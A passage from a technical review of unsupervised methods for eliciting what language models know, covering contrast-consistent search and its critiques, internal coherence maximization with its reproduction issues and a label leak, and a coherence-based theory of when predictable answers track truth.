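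Their first theorem says that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question mentions bats and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0, so no probe can have a lower loss. The averaged answer is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q). The probe therefore outputs "Yes" for every question about bats and "No" for every other question, including "Are cats mammals?"

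A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, since σ only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe, however imperfect, and turns it into one that gives any chosen set of answers at the same loss. It needs a small repair to the confidence loss. The original version rewards probabilities near 0 but ignores those near 1, which pushes the probabilities downwards for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with

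L_conf = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}².

Let g be the answers we want. Go through the questions one at a time. If the probe already gives the answer in g, leave it alone. If it gives the opposite answer, replace both of its probabilities for that question, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), by 1 minus their value. Three things follow for each question that we change:

- The consistency loss was [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]². It becomes [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², which is the same number, since squaring removes the sign.
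- The confidence loss takes the smallest of four numbers. The replacement swaps each probability with its complement, so the four numbers are the same as before.
- The averaged answer p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, which moves it to the other side of 0.5.

In the bat example, 0.20 and 0.70 become 0.80 and 0.30. The consistency loss is still 0.01 and the repaired confidence loss is still 0.04, but the averaged answer moves from 0.25 to 0.75, so the probe now classifies the claim that bats are blind as true.

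We can flip the answer to each question independently, so n questions have 2ⁿ sets of answers with equal loss. Logic allows the same number of labellings for n unrelated statements.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe applies the same weights to every question, so it can answer according to whether a question mentions bats only if the activations carry that information in a suitable form. This restriction is weaker on a small training set. If a model has more activations than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually produce almost any pattern of answers on those texts, though the pattern need not hold on new ones.

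The theorems show that a low loss does not by itself imply that CCS has found the truth. If CCS does find the truth, something other than the loss must have favoured it, such as the way the model arranges its activations, the choice of prompt or the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues think CCS learns whichever feature is most prominent. When they added irrelevant or misleading features to the text, CCS often learned those instead of the truth.

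Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued that coherence cannot isolate truth. One of their examples is the property "true and commonly believed". They are right that the probabilities of a statement having and lacking this property must add up to 1, but CCS compares a statement with its negation. "Bats are not blind" is true but not commonly believed, and "Bats are blind" is false. Neither has the property, so a probe that tracked it would fail the consistency test. Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "believed by most people", is close to "what a human would say" and passes the test.

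### What produces the accuracy

If the loss fits every feature equally well, it can't explain the 71% accuracy. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, attributes the accuracy to the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, so once the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed, the main remaining difference may be that one is true and the other false.

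Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The other searches for a direction along which the points form two clusters. Emmons calculated that these methods reached 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. The accuracies in the current version of Burns and colleagues' paper are slightly closer, at 70.1% and 70.2% against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer to individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

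It is tempting to conclude that consistency does no work, since PCA has no rule about negation. But Emmons shows, with a derivation he credits to Nora Belrose, that PCA on the differences rewards something very similar. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. After the group averages have been subtracted, the variance of the difference is

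Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the comparison shows that the particular CCS loss isn't needed on these datasets, but not that opposite scores within a pair are irrelevant.

Fabien Roger's experiments raised a different doubt by showing that probes with random, untrained weights can be surprisingly accurate when the test labels are used to choose their sign. Trained probes still did better, but these results make untrained probes a fairer comparison than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues adopted Roger's random baseline.

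Roger also trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. If CCS had located a single direction for truth, the second probe should have been much less accurate than the first. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% with the second probe, and only slightly over all twenty. On new questions, the loss was sometimes worse than the 0.2 that a constant answer achieves, even though most of the answers were right. This can happen when a probe is badly wrong about one text in a pair but more confidently right about the other, since the average is still on the correct side. These results describe favourable cases, because they came from datasets on which a supervised probe could reach at least 90% accuracy.

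High accuracy with a poor loss suggests that the probabilities mean little. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) provide further support for this in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They improved the accuracy with a different loss, although their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5.

Levinstein and Herrmann found the opposite combination, a good loss with poor accuracy. They tested LLaMA 30b on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The CCS losses were between 0.003 and 0.013, far below 0.2, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. In the model's last layer, the probes gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both parts of the loss perfectly.

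Subtracting the group averages was supposed to prevent this. It makes the two groups equal on average, but they can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread. The published figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can exploit such differences more easily than a linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann say the other variants they tried had similar outcomes. They expect a better normalisation could fix this failure, but their objection to coherence as a test of truth would remain.

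By the end of 2023, opinion of CCS had cooled. In *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a post that accompanied their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimated a chance of over 95% that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. A later reviewer, commenting beneath Burns's essay, praised the paper for showing that a simple method could make progress on a problem many thought hopeless. But the reviewer judged that plain CCS was not a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge and that most of its performance came from the contrast pairs. Another reader replied that people had greatly overrated the experiments, but that the essay's ideas had held up well.

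### The role of consistency, revisited in 2025

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, re-examined what each loss contributes. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, using five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone.

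The confidence loss must do more than prevent the trivial solution in which the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in probes trained on the consistency loss alone, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training data do not vary, and accuracy barely improved.

The example about bats shows why the confidence loss is needed. Suppose the probe used the first activation instead of the second, with weights θ = (1, 0). After subtraction, this activation is only 0.1 for one text and 0.2 for the other. The probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.550, and the consistency loss is about 0.006, which is better than the original probe's 0.01. Yet the two texts have scores of the same sign, and the direction contains nothing of interest. It looks consistent only because all its values are small. The confidence loss steers the probe away from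 such directions and towards those in which the activations vary a lot.

That remedy is crude, since the direction with the most variation may have nothing to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variation. One version of their method looks for the θ that minimises

Σ(θ · φ̃(x⁺) + θ · φ̃(x⁻))² / Σ[(θ · φ̃(x⁺))² + (θ · φ̃(x⁻))²],

with both sums over all the pairs. For our single pair, the second activation gives 0.29/2.65, or about 0.11, and the first gives 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. The ranking is now the right way round. This is a standard problem in linear algebra, an eigenproblem, with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. (CCS was quite sensitive to it on some datasets. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had earlier proposed a variant that converged more stably.)

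The comparison with PCA is the most informative part. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer word, PCA did about as well as CCS on most datasets, as Emmons would expect. When they read them at the full stop after it, PCA failed on three:

| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 99% |
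| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

The information about truth was still there. On the cities data, for instance, the direction with the second-largest variation was 97% accurate, but PCA picked the direction with the largest, which tracked something else. So the finding that PCA nearly matches CCS depends on truth being the most prominent difference within the pairs. When it isn't, consistency can find a direction that variation alone would miss.

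The exact solution also ranks all the other directions by consistency, which gives a warning sign that needs no labels. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in one main feature, but if several do, there is more than one candidate for truth. On COPA, a dataset about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, two directions stood out. The most consistent one picked the right answer no more often than guessing would. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores, they found that it tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. They needed labels to find out which direction was more accurate, because both were consistent and the more consistent one didn't track the right answer.

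## Labels that predict one another: internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in June 2025. Many labellings break no rule of logic, and among these ICM favours the ones in which a base model can predict each label well from all the others. Wen and colleagues offer this as an answer to the main objection to CCS, which is that many prominent features obey the same logical rules as truth.

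### The score

A base model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If it reads several claims, each followed by "True" or "False", it can often work out what the labels have in common and apply it to the next claim. ICM uses this ability to score a set D of examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. For each example in turn, it puts all the others in the prompt with their labels, adds xᵢ, and records the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. The mutual predictability of the set is the sum of the logarithms:

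P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

The sum is close to coherence, the joint log-probability of all the labels. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that coherence conditions each label only on the ones before it.

A high score means that the labels follow a pattern the model can recognise, and some such patterns are trivial. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will tend to predict another "True" whatever the claim is. The table shows this for the four statements about cats and bats, with made-up probabilities:

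| Labelling | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | Penalty I(D) | P(D) − I(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything is true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 |
| the truth | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| bats are blind, cats are mammals | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.47 | 0 | −1.47 |
| the truth with every label swapped | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

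On predictability alone, "everything is true" wins. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Calling all four statements true creates two contradictions, and the double sum counts each of them twice. With the penalty, the truth comes first. The rule about negation could not have separated the last three rows, and the model's predictions do. But if this model had found the folk belief about bats easier to predict than the facts, the third row would have won.

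The full score is U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), where α sets the weight of predictability. The last column of the table uses α = 1. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which gives contradictions so little relative weight that labelling everything true would score about −25, higher than the correct labels at about −45. They found that maximising U left many contradictions in the labels, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

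How much a rule excludes depends on its wording. For maths problems, the rule is that two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct. This rules out labelling every solution true but allows labelling every solution false, since they might all be wrong.

### The search

A set of 1,000 examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so ICM can't score them all. It uses a method inspired by simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on, to avoid getting stuck, and becomes stricter with time:

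1. Choose about eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example. It may be new, or it may already have a label that needs revising. New examples with a logical link to labelled ones are more likely to come up, for instance by a factor of 100.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and take the one with the highest score.
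5. Calculate the change in the score, Δ. If Δ is positive, keep the new labels. If not, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T). Then go back to step 2.

The temperature T at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n). A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search makes the repair before it decides whether to accept a new label, because a correct label may contradict wrong labels already in the set. If the search decided first, it would often reject the correct label.

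The search starts with eight random labels as a compromise. With none, the model performs near chance because it has no labelled examples of the task. When Wen and colleagues labelled every example at the start, either at random or with the model's own first answers, the search often got stuck. These few labels add little noise, and later steps can correct them. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

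After the search, researchers put the labelled examples in a prompt or train the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. People still write the task description and the consistency rules, so the method is unsupervised only if they can write those rules without knowing the answers.

### What the labels achieved

Wen and colleagues' main experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other tasks. They turned three benchmarks into true-or-false questions. TruthfulQA has answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K has solutions to school maths problems, and Alpaca has pairs of chatbot responses, of which one is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. The comparison with CCS used the better of the two possible directions for each CCS probe:

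| | Model's own answers, no examples | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM did as well as training on golden labels, the benchmarks' own reference answers, except that it did moderately worse on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model. On Alpaca, it beat training on crowdsourced labels, which came from one person per example. The test answers there were the majority vote of four people, so ICM predicted a group's preferences better than training on individuals' labels did. That is useful for building a chatbot, but this test has no standard of truth beyond what people prefer.

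At guessing a blogger's gender, ICM matched the 80% accuracy that the model had reached with correct labels, well above the annotators' 60%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels, which were right on only 53.8% of the training examples, did not bring out this ability.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. The instruction asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. The labelling "the sun poem is better" is perfectly consistent and simple to state, but nothing directed the search towards it. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts already salient to the model.

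Another experiment tested whether these models simply tolerate noisy labels. Wen and colleagues made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had errors in random places. Models prompted with these did substantially worse, probably because ICM's errors are ones the model would make itself and so fit the pattern it takes from the correct labels, whereas random errors disturb that pattern.

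Without the consistency rules, the search on Alpaca almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. But on TruthfulQA this was rare, and the results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that consistency mainly prevents collapse.

### An assistant trained without human ratings

The paper's two versions differ most in how they describe an attempt to train a complete chatbot. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced the human preferences with labels from ICM.

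In the first version, ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons from the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reward model trained on these labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons, and a final reward model trained on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. Each of the two was then used to train an assistant. The assistant trained with the ICM-based model won 60% of head-to-head matchups with the human-supervised assistant, as judged by a third reward model. Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92% of its matchups with the human-supervised assistant.

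The later version uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and reports an assistant that matches its human-supervised counterpart on average, whereas the first version had claimed an improvement. Its tests of reward models show why ICM's advantage may shrink. When trained on about 5,000 comparisons, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with ICM's labels than with human labels, but Claude 4 Sonnet did better with human labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models scored close to chance, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% with human labels. Here the model learned something from people that it did not already have in an accessible form. ICM kept its advantage where human labels were scarce. Models trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM scored higher than those trained on 512 labelled by people, by 6 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

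Work on this scale needed a different algorithm, because thousands of long examples don't fit in a prompt. The scalable variant first has the model label every example. It then divides the data into several parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Within each group of logically linked examples, it keeps the most confident label and changes the others to agree with it. The process repeats for several rounds. This variant has no random start, no cooling rule and no step that calculates the score U.

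### Taking the algorithm apart

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which ingredients of ICM produce its accuracy. They tested simple methods that use some of the ingredients but never calculate mutual predictability, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between no examples and golden labels each method closed. On GSM8K, for instance, the base model was right about 51% of the time without examples and up to 68% with golden-labeled examples in its prompt. Four examples with random labels raised its accuracy to about 61%, closing 10 points of the 17-point gap.

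Random labels can help because the examples still show the model what kind of task it faces and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label was within one point of golden examples. The next method, bootstrapping, puts the model's own answers from one round into the prompt for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues used two rounds and enforced the consistency rules after each:

| Share of the gap recovered | In prompts | By fine-tuning |
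|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning experiments, the model labelled a batch of 512 examples, trained on it and moved on to the next. With more than one round, selecting only the most confident answers for the next round made little difference. The two rounds were hardly needed on the blog posts, because the base model already scored about 75% without examples and golden labels gave about 78%. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the base model without examples.

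So nearly matching the performance of golden labels on these benchmarks is a weak test. An explicit search for the most mutually predictable set of labels seems to add little. Mutual predictability may still matter, because a model that chooses each label in view of earlier ones will tend to make the labels predict one another. One of the researchers had already written below the forum post by Wen and colleagues that the follow-up work had made them doubt that mutual predictability was "load-bearing". A reader who had tried to replicate ICM replied that consistency, together with words such as "truthfulness" in the task description, appeared to matter more.

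Shrivastava and colleagues also applied the idea to probes. They looked for consistent labels that a probe could predict on examples it had not trained on. This worked about as well as CCS, and they think both methods succeed because each favours a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin.

Parity with golden labels also depended on the amount of data. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained around 10 points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can learn new things from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They did not run ICM at this size.

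### A consistency rule that contained the answers

The most serious finding concerns TruthfulQA. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that the rule for this benchmark is that two different answers to one question cannot both be labelled correct. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the experiments used a stronger rule, built from the reference answers. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their reference labels matched and opposite labels if they differed.

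A question with six answers has 64 possible labellings, but this rule leaves only the correct one and its reverse. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are marked false, so the rule requires them to share a label. A model that knows London is a capital can then label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. Calling all four true would also look absurd in a prompt, which makes the correct labelling easier to predict.

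Wen and colleagues suspected that their results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments on a copy of the data without labels, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code. Those checks would catch a program that accidentally trained on the labels, but would miss the information in the groups if the groups stayed in the data.

The leak affects the TruthfulQA result, which bears most directly on truth. TruthfulQA is the only one of the three benchmarks where the usual human answer is often wrong, so 91% accuracy there would have been good evidence that ICM finds something other than what a human would say. The leak probably doesn't account for all of the 91%, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, and each round of bootstrapping moved prompts closer to the accuracy of golden labels. It is unclear how much of the 91% would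 remain without the leak.

### Failed reproductions and cost

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM with the published code, although the original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told them they had had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would preserve the higher accuracy, but finding the peak requires the correct labels that ICM is meant to do without.

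The published prompts also had a small flaw: they ended with a space. Llama models normally treat a space as part of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in one makes them more likely to continue with a number. After "The capital of France is" and a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space helped somewhat when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had random ones. The published ICM results used the flawed prompts, so ICM might do better than its comparison with the simple methods suggests.

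The two versions of the paper also describe the amount of computation differently. In the first, ICM needs two to four forward passes per example, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a prompt. The later version gives the same numbers but calls them iterations, which means far more computation because each iteration recalculates the score and so requires a pass for every example labelled so far. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that labelling n examples takes at least n/2 passes per example on average, or 128 for a set of 256. That took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues later used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their tests with features more prominent than truth, and it too lost accuracy.

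Some of Wen and colleagues' claims still hold. Without seeing any golden labels, base models can nearly match the accuracy achieved with a few thousand of them on several benchmarks. The simple methods strengthen that finding because it no longer depends on one fragile algorithm. The sun-poem failure also still stands. But the idea that maximising mutual predictability explains the success has lost support, and so has the hope that this property had singled out the truth where CCS could not.

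### Moral judgements and national opinions

Later researchers have applied ICM to questions of value, and some have had more success running it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), tested four open models on moral judgements. On Norm Bank, a benchmark of everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM's labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than the chat versions' answers did.

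The second benchmark, ETHICS, divides its questions by moral framework, and the results varied a good deal between them:

| Accuracy without examples → with ICM | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% |

Scores on questions of justice and duty fell in between, at about 80% for the smaller Llama model. The utilitarian questions ask which of two similar experiences is more pleasant, for example whether a game of hide and seek is more pleasant when it makes a little brother giggle or when it tires him out enough for a nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on these questions to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason, given the results for the sun poems, is that the annotators' ranking of pleasures is not a salient concept in the model.

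In the third test, the models judged statements that a particular group has a particular human right, for example that poor people should have the right to own property. Base models made errors on 12.0% of them, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%, which Alizadeh and colleagues interpret as a reduction in social bias. The test counts a failure to affirm a right as an error, so labelling every statement true would give a perfect score. Mutual predictability favours that labelling when no rule blocks it, so this result is much weaker evidence than the other two.

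These scores measure how well ICM recovers widely shared human opinions, not moral truth. Norm Bank is explicitly a record of what its participants thought, and ETHICS keeps only questions on which most annotators agreed.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) aimed to recover opinions. Feng is also an author of the ICM paper. They ran ICM separately for each of 13 countries on the same survey questions, naming the country in the prompt, and used the labels as examples for predicting that country's most common answers to other questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was 71.7% using ICM's labels and 71.2% using labels from the actual survey. For American Democrats, Republicans and Independents, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places did worse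 than ICM's, by about eight points on both surveys.

This success complicates the use of ICM to identify truth. With the same model, ICM returned one set of answers for Japan and another for Jordan, and both were coherent enough to generalise. Its answers depend on what the prompt asks about. A prompt that asks for truth may steer ICM towards the truth, or towards whatever the model associates with the word.

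The method also needs a model that has learned a lot about the group. ICM's examples brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions for Brazil worse. With the small model OLMo-3-7B, the examples lowered performance on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues then added a little human input for the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, they fixed the four least certain labels to the real survey answers and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact size of the gain may not replicate. But accuracy rose in all three countries while the coherence score fell, which means the search on its own had found labels that predicted one another better but matched the country's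 real opinions less.

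## Why joint predictability can track truth

In the experiments with ICM, labels that predicted one another were usually right, but for Nigeria's survey answers a higher score went with worse labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Tianyi Qiu, Ahmed Ismail and colleagues, offers a theory of when predictability and accuracy go together. On this theory, the search for predictable answers only brings out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

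### Coherence and mutual predictability

Coherence is the joint log-probability that a model gives to a set of answers. It can be added up one answer at a time:

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, the answered questions before n).

The order of the answers would make no difference for a model that followed the rules of probability perfectly, but real language models at best approximate this. Mutual predictability, the ICM score, conditions each answer on both earlier and later ones.

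The paper illustrates coherence with two questions, about the sauce someone puts on burgers and the sauce they have with fries. A model gives the pairs of answers these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | about 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | about 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

On a burger, mayonnaise has a total probability of 0.3 and mustard has 0.35. On fries, mayonnaise has 0.3 and ketchup has 0.35. A model that takes the questions one at a time therefore won't choose mayonnaise for either. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Similarly, true answers could be the most coherent set even if each is less probable on its own than some false answer, provided they support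 one another strongly enough.

Mutual predictability is also higher for mayonnaise here. Each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so the pair scores 0, the highest possible value, while mustard with ketchup scores log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.5 = −2. But the two measures can differ. If one person in a hundred has honey on both and nobody has it on only one, the honey pair also scores 0 on mutual predictability, although its coherence is only log₂ 0.01 = −6.64. Mutual predictability measures how well the answers predict each other, but not how probable the whole set is. With many questions the difference usually shrinks, because after hundreds of examples, the rest change a model's predictions little.

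To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to the others. Debate between two copies of a model is a case with only two questions. In the long run, the sampler visits each set of answers in proportion to 2 to the power βχ, where a larger β favours coherent sets more strongly. Mayonnaise on both would get 30% of the visits with β = 1 and 79% with β = 5. But the sampler can take a very long time to reach these proportions. It can get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both only by passing through a pair with mayonnaise on only one, which has almost no probability. A real search may therefore stop at a set far from the most coherent.

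### Short descriptions and labelled questions

An efficient code gives more probable messages shorter descriptions. The ideal length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits, so a set of answers with coherence χ takes about −χ bits to describe. If a model predicts each of 100 answers with probability 0.9 given the earlier ones, the whole set takes about 15 bits. If it can only guess between two options each time, with probability 0.5 for each, the set takes 100 bits.

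Short descriptions are useful because there are few of them. At most 1,024 sets of answers can have a description of 10 bits or less. If one of these sets agrees with many answers that people already know to be correct, the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take N questions at random and label them correctly. Let α_train be the accuracy of a set of answers on these questions and α its accuracy on all the questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

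|α − α_train| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies of a 20-bit set of answers can differ by at most 15 percentage points. For a 500-bit set, the limit is 71 points, which is almost no guarantee.

The theorem limits the gap between accuracy on the labelled questions and accuracy on the others, but both can still be low. A short set of answers that gets only 10% of the labelled questions right will do about as badly on the others. Without any labelled questions, N is 0 and there is no bound. So the theorem explains why coherence can make a few labels more useful, but it doesn't yet justify trusting coherence without labels.

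### Choosing the prior

The probabilities that define coherence come from a particular model, which serves as the prior. Qiu and colleagues ask which prior P gives the best guarantee if someone picks the answers π̂ that maximise

α_train(π) − √[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

that is, accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for long descriptions. Let Q be the distribution that correct answers come from. Then for very small δ, and leaving out a correction that becomes negligible, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

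α(π̂) ≥ E_Q[α(π)] − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

Here E_Q[α(π)] is the average accuracy of answers drawn from Q, and H(Q) measures how unpredictable those answers are. KL(Q‖P) is the number of extra bits needed to describe them with a code designed for P instead of Q. (The published formula gives H(Q) the opposite sign, which conflicts with the paper's proof but doesn't affect the choice of prior.) Only KL(Q‖P) depends on the prior P, so the guarantee is best when P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation to Q available in practice.

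They caution that the theorem is about maximising a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so a method with the best guarantee can still be less accurate than others on ordinary problems. They also point out that anyone could subtract something from a valid lower bound and call a method optimal for the result. They haven't compared coherence with other penalties against overfitting.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to real models. Q produces correct answers, but a model that approximates its pretraining text very closely can still be far from Q wherever many people make the same mistake.

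Methods such as ICM have no term for accuracy on labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone amounts to the same thing as the penalised objective, provided that the number of unlabelled questions is roughly comparable to the number of similar examples in the training data. Their argument relies on two approximations that they don't prove, one of which is that a model's total training loss falls in proportion to its accuracy. But it starts from an identity that holds exactly for an ideal learner. If A is the set of new answers and B is the pretraining data,

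log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A).

Since B is fixed, the answers that are most probable after pretraining also maximise the right-hand side. They have a short description and help to predict the pretraining data. These two properties supply the supervision in a method that uses no labels. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) likewise starts from the premise that self-improvement cannot create information that the model lacks. Coherence therefore favours the truth only where the true answers are the most compressible set under the model's prior.

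### When an error is easier to compress

Critics might worry that a search for coherent answers will end in a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining data contradict most such theories, which makes them less coherent. They say the search succeeds if the truth is more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. That condition seems too weak for a thorough search, which will return the truth only if it is the most coherent set.

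Consider ten questions about capital cities. The capital is the largest city in France, Japan, Britain, Egypt, Peru and Mexico, but not in Australia, Canada, Turkey or Brazil. Someone who assumes that it always is will answer Sydney, Toronto, Istanbul and São Paulo for the last four. Suppose that a small model has picked up this habit from its training text and remembers the exceptions poorly. When the answers follow the habit, it gives each one a probability of 0.8. When they are all true, it gives the six regular capitals 0.7 each and the four exceptions 0.25 each. A better-informed model gives every true answer 0.95. The description lengths are then:

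| | Always the largest city | The true capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.2 bits | 11.1 bits |
| Better-informed model | 7.3 bits | 0.7 bits |

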